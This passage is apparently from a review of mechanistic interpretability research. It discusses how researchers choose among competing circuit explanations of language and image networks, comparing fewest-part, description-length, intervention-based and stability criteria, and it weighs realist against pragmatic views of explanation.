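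Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, copying all 12 neurons made the model rank the intermediate step above the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. The smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked separately.

A single mechanism could also produce this. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the scores by 0.5 towards Simba, and Scar starts 2 points ahead. Any five neurons can put Simba ahead, so many pairs of sufficient subsets don't overlap, even though all 12 neurons do the same job and could form one variable. If Scar starts 4 points ahead, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap.

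The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the answer's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was larger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. The study also covers only the last token of the prompt and neurons that Yavuz had already selected for their effects.

The copying study by Makou and colleagues supports the same conclusion for whole circuits. The overlap between two searches on the same kind of token was 0.38 to 0.79, depending on the model. To test whether such differences mattered, the researchers added connections found for only one kind of token to a core shared by all kinds. The resulting accuracy gain on other kinds of tokens was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own kind, so the connections weren't specialised.

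Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that differ by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit already found. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they found circuits A and B, which have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task and that no single circuit should count as *the* mechanism.

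However, their ablation casts doubt on whether B is a second working mechanism inside the full network. When they removed A and kept everything else, 93% of B's connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Either the shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with B. The search may also have assembled a new mechanism, since it could choose from over 32,000 connections.

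In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disagrees more directly with the idea that different circuits do the same thing. Mahale searched for circuits on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings that other researchers had used, including the search method, type of ablation, evaluation metric and circuit size. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to the early layers and 44% to the late ones.

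The circuits also behaved differently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Mahale concludes that the search isn't finding different forms of one mechanism.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from which circuits each study accepted. Makou and colleagues used one search method and one size threshold per model, and in all but the smallest model their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. About half of Mahale's circuits came from settings that scored a circuit by how much removing it hurt performance, and a circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. The two studies also used different tasks and models. Mahale's result shows that the usual range of settings can lead to contradictory claims, but it doesn't refute Makou and colleagues' finding about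 circuits that work well.

### When two interpretations are the same

Part of the disagreement is about what "the same mechanism" means. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a new explanation, while Makou and colleagues treat circuits as equivalent if they work on each other's inputs.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a definition that ignores location. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper approximates the definition:

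1. Take two networks and make variants of each by altering components that aren't in its circuit. The variants should keep the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, and vice versa.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, nothing distinguishes the two networks and the score is 1.

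On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

The method compares networks without describing their algorithms, so it can't choose between two graphs of one network. It also needs a circuit first, because the researcher has to know which components are safe to alter. If two very different circuits both seem valid, the choice between them affects which variants the researcher makes.

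### Fewest parts

Choosing the graph with the fewest parts is a popular rule, but finding that graph is hard. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small network where removing one unit at a time fails. For inputs x between 0 and 1, it computes

v₁ = max(0, x),  v₂ = max(0, x),  v₃ = x,  output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃

The output is always x. Removing v₁ or v₃ changes it to 0, and removing v₂ changes it to 2x. A search that removes one unit at a time therefore stops immediately and keeps all three. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so v₃ alone is enough.

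*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example can prove that a circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit works requires ruling out all the smaller ones. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, which can form about 5.7 billion sets of five or fewer. A paper that reports a "minimal" circuit has usually shown only that its search couldn't shrink the circuit further.

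Even an exhaustive search can end in a tie. If two neurons always have the same activation and the same outgoing weights, and either is enough to produce the right answer, a graph that uses one is as small as a graph that uses the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with a symmetry that swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

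Size may be a poor guide even when there isn't a tie. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. In Olah's toy model of transcoders, the sparser feature misdescribed the layer. Size is most useful for removing parts the graph doesn't need to pass any test, after the researcher has checked that the graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

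### Shortest description

Under a rule based on description length, the researcher adds up the symbols needed to write down the graph, the alignment map and a list of the graph's errors, then chooses the graph with the lowest total. This has an advantage over counting nodes, because a complicated map or a combined model with many groups of inputs also increases the total.

The result depends on which operations count as basic. The table gives the number of operations each XOR algorithm needs.

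| Basic operations | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 5 |
| AND, OR, NOT, and "AND NOT" as one step | 3 | 3 |
| OR and "AND NOT" only | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, algorithm 1 has to build "a AND b" from two steps, as a AND NOT (a AND NOT b). The preferred algorithm therefore changes with the notation, even though the network stays the same. Large differences in length are more informative, because translating one notation into another usually adds little length. For example, a table of a million answers will be longer than a short formula in any reasonable notation.

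### Interventions on which the candidates disagree

The most direct way to choose between graphs is to run interventions on which they predict different results. Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. List the candidate graphs that fit the recorded data.
2. Find the smallest permitted intervention on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Perform it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
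4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on all permitted interventions up to a chosen size.

If the correct graph was on the list, every remaining graph predicts the results of all those interventions correctly. Several graphs may remain, but their differences don't affect these predictions.

They tested this on image networks, using pictures of three coloured digits. The first digit determines whether the network should judge the second or the third. The candidate graphs differ in whether the network judges each digit's size from its shape, its hue or a mixture. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per picture to settle all changes up to the chosen size. Whenever the correct graph was among the candidates, the remaining graphs predicted the network's output to within 0.05 on every permitted intervention.

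The procedure can fail without warning if every candidate is wrong in the same way. In three networks, the researchers added a route that bypassed the unit for the first digit, so setting that unit had no effect. All the candidates predicted an effect, so there was no disagreement for the procedure to test. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit and covered the widest range, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee.

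Random interventions can catch such errors. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the surviving graphs are wrong on 5% of interventions, about 60 random interventions give a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A researcher should therefore use targeted interventions to choose between candidate graphs, then new random ones to check the chosen graph.

### Stability across inputs and ablation types

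A graph that changes whenever the researcher changes a reasonable setting isn't ready to report. Some settings matter more than others. In Mahale's study, pairs of circuits led to different written claims about the model 73% of the time. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered this to 59%, but holding the prompt sample fixed lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. Repeating a search on new prompts from the same template is therefore a weak test of stability.

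How a researcher tests a circuit can matter as much as how they find it. Makou and colleagues ran the circuits they found in two ways. One kept only the selected connections. The other kept every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that connections selected for one kind of token had a small advantage on that kind. The advantage was statistically significant when they replaced activations with values from altered inputs, but not when they used averages, and it almost disappeared when they used zeros.

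Makou and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the connections that appeared in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five points. Core connections were much more likely to reappear across runs than those that seemed specific to one kind of token.

But a very stable result can still be misleading. Yavuz also selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, chose the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for ten new ones, and the same neuron had the largest effect on all 20 questions.

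However, replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons didn't seem to carry information about a particular city. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relies on. A graph that uses these neurons as the variable "capital" would be wrong, even though it would pass the stability checks.

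### Predicting or editing behaviour

An explanation should let a researcher predict what the network will do in new situations or change its behaviour in a chosen way. If that is its only purpose, a graph should be judged by how well it serves that purpose, and it doesn't matter if another graph works equally well.

A successful edit is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Yavuz's *Lion King* intervention made the models begin their answers with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, which suggests that the 12 neurons represent that step. But copying those neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the answer, regardless of what the new activations represented. The parasite features in the Llama addition experiment also produced the expected edits, although they probably weren't part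 of the calculation.

Edits are more informative when the candidates predict different results. In the XOR example, forcing u to 0 on the input (0, 1) gives 0 under algorithm 1 and 1 under algorithm 2. An edit whose result both algorithms predict correctly gives no reason to prefer either one.

### What networks with known graphs show

Researchers can check selection rules on networks whose mechanisms they built. In the study by Khanzadeh and colleagues, six of the networks judged digit size by a known mixture of shape and hue. The correct graph was among the candidates for 95% of the pictures, and 98% of the guarantees were correct.

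*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* tests its method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implement six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 transformers for each. Similarity scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method recovered both the individual algorithm groups and the broader sorting and counting groups, though it was given the components it could safely alter.

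Swaps can also recover a known graph when the map is simple enough and the right graph is among the candidates, as in the And-Or networks described earlier. There is less evidence for the other rules. According to Méloux and colleagues, ACDC's developers reported that its pruning fully recovered a toy model's circuit, but pruning can miss a smaller circuit, as in the network with v₁, v₂ and v₃. None of these studies tests description length, and none compares all five rules on the same networks.

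Shared benchmarks allow fairer comparisons between methods, but they define success differently. Tracr turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench consists of transformers trained to contain a known circuit. On both, a method scores well if it finds the known circuit. On MIB, which uses ordinary language models, a circuit scores well if it performs well with few components. Chen and colleagues object that all three assume a single correct or minimal circuit, so a different circuit that works equally well could get a low score.

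The objection is weaker for networks from Tracr and InterpBench, which were made to implement a known circuit. A method that returns a different circuit has failed to recover the known one, even if its circuit gives the right answers. An ordinary language model has no known circuit to check against, and a small circuit with a high score could still be one of many such circuits.

A high rank on a benchmark may not carry over to another task either. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, but on their copying task, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%.

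### Must one graph be correct?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two views of what makes an explanation good. On the realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and an explanation is correct if it describes that algorithm. A realist needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, so the 45,500 explanations of one XOR network are a serious problem. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it is useful for some task, and several can be good at once.

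Méloux and colleagues present arguments for accepting several explanations and for seeking a single one. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. But people tend to want a single coherent account, and incompatible explanations leave them feeling that they don't understand. Those who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter tests, such as requiring a graph to account for every part of the network, with causal evidence for leaving any part out.

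The realists are right that there are facts to discover, because the network's weights determine the result of every intervention. A graph that predicts the wrong result is wrong, even if it is useful elsewhere. But these facts don't determine a single correct level of detail. In the two-layer XOR network, each algorithm accurately describes a different layer, and the only answer to which one the network "really" uses is the larger graph that contains both.

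The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable when graphs differ in detail or location, but not when their predictions contradict each other. If one report on GPT-2 small claims that ablating certain early-layer connections will stop the model from choosing the right name, and another claims that the same ablation will have no effect, at least one of them is wrong.
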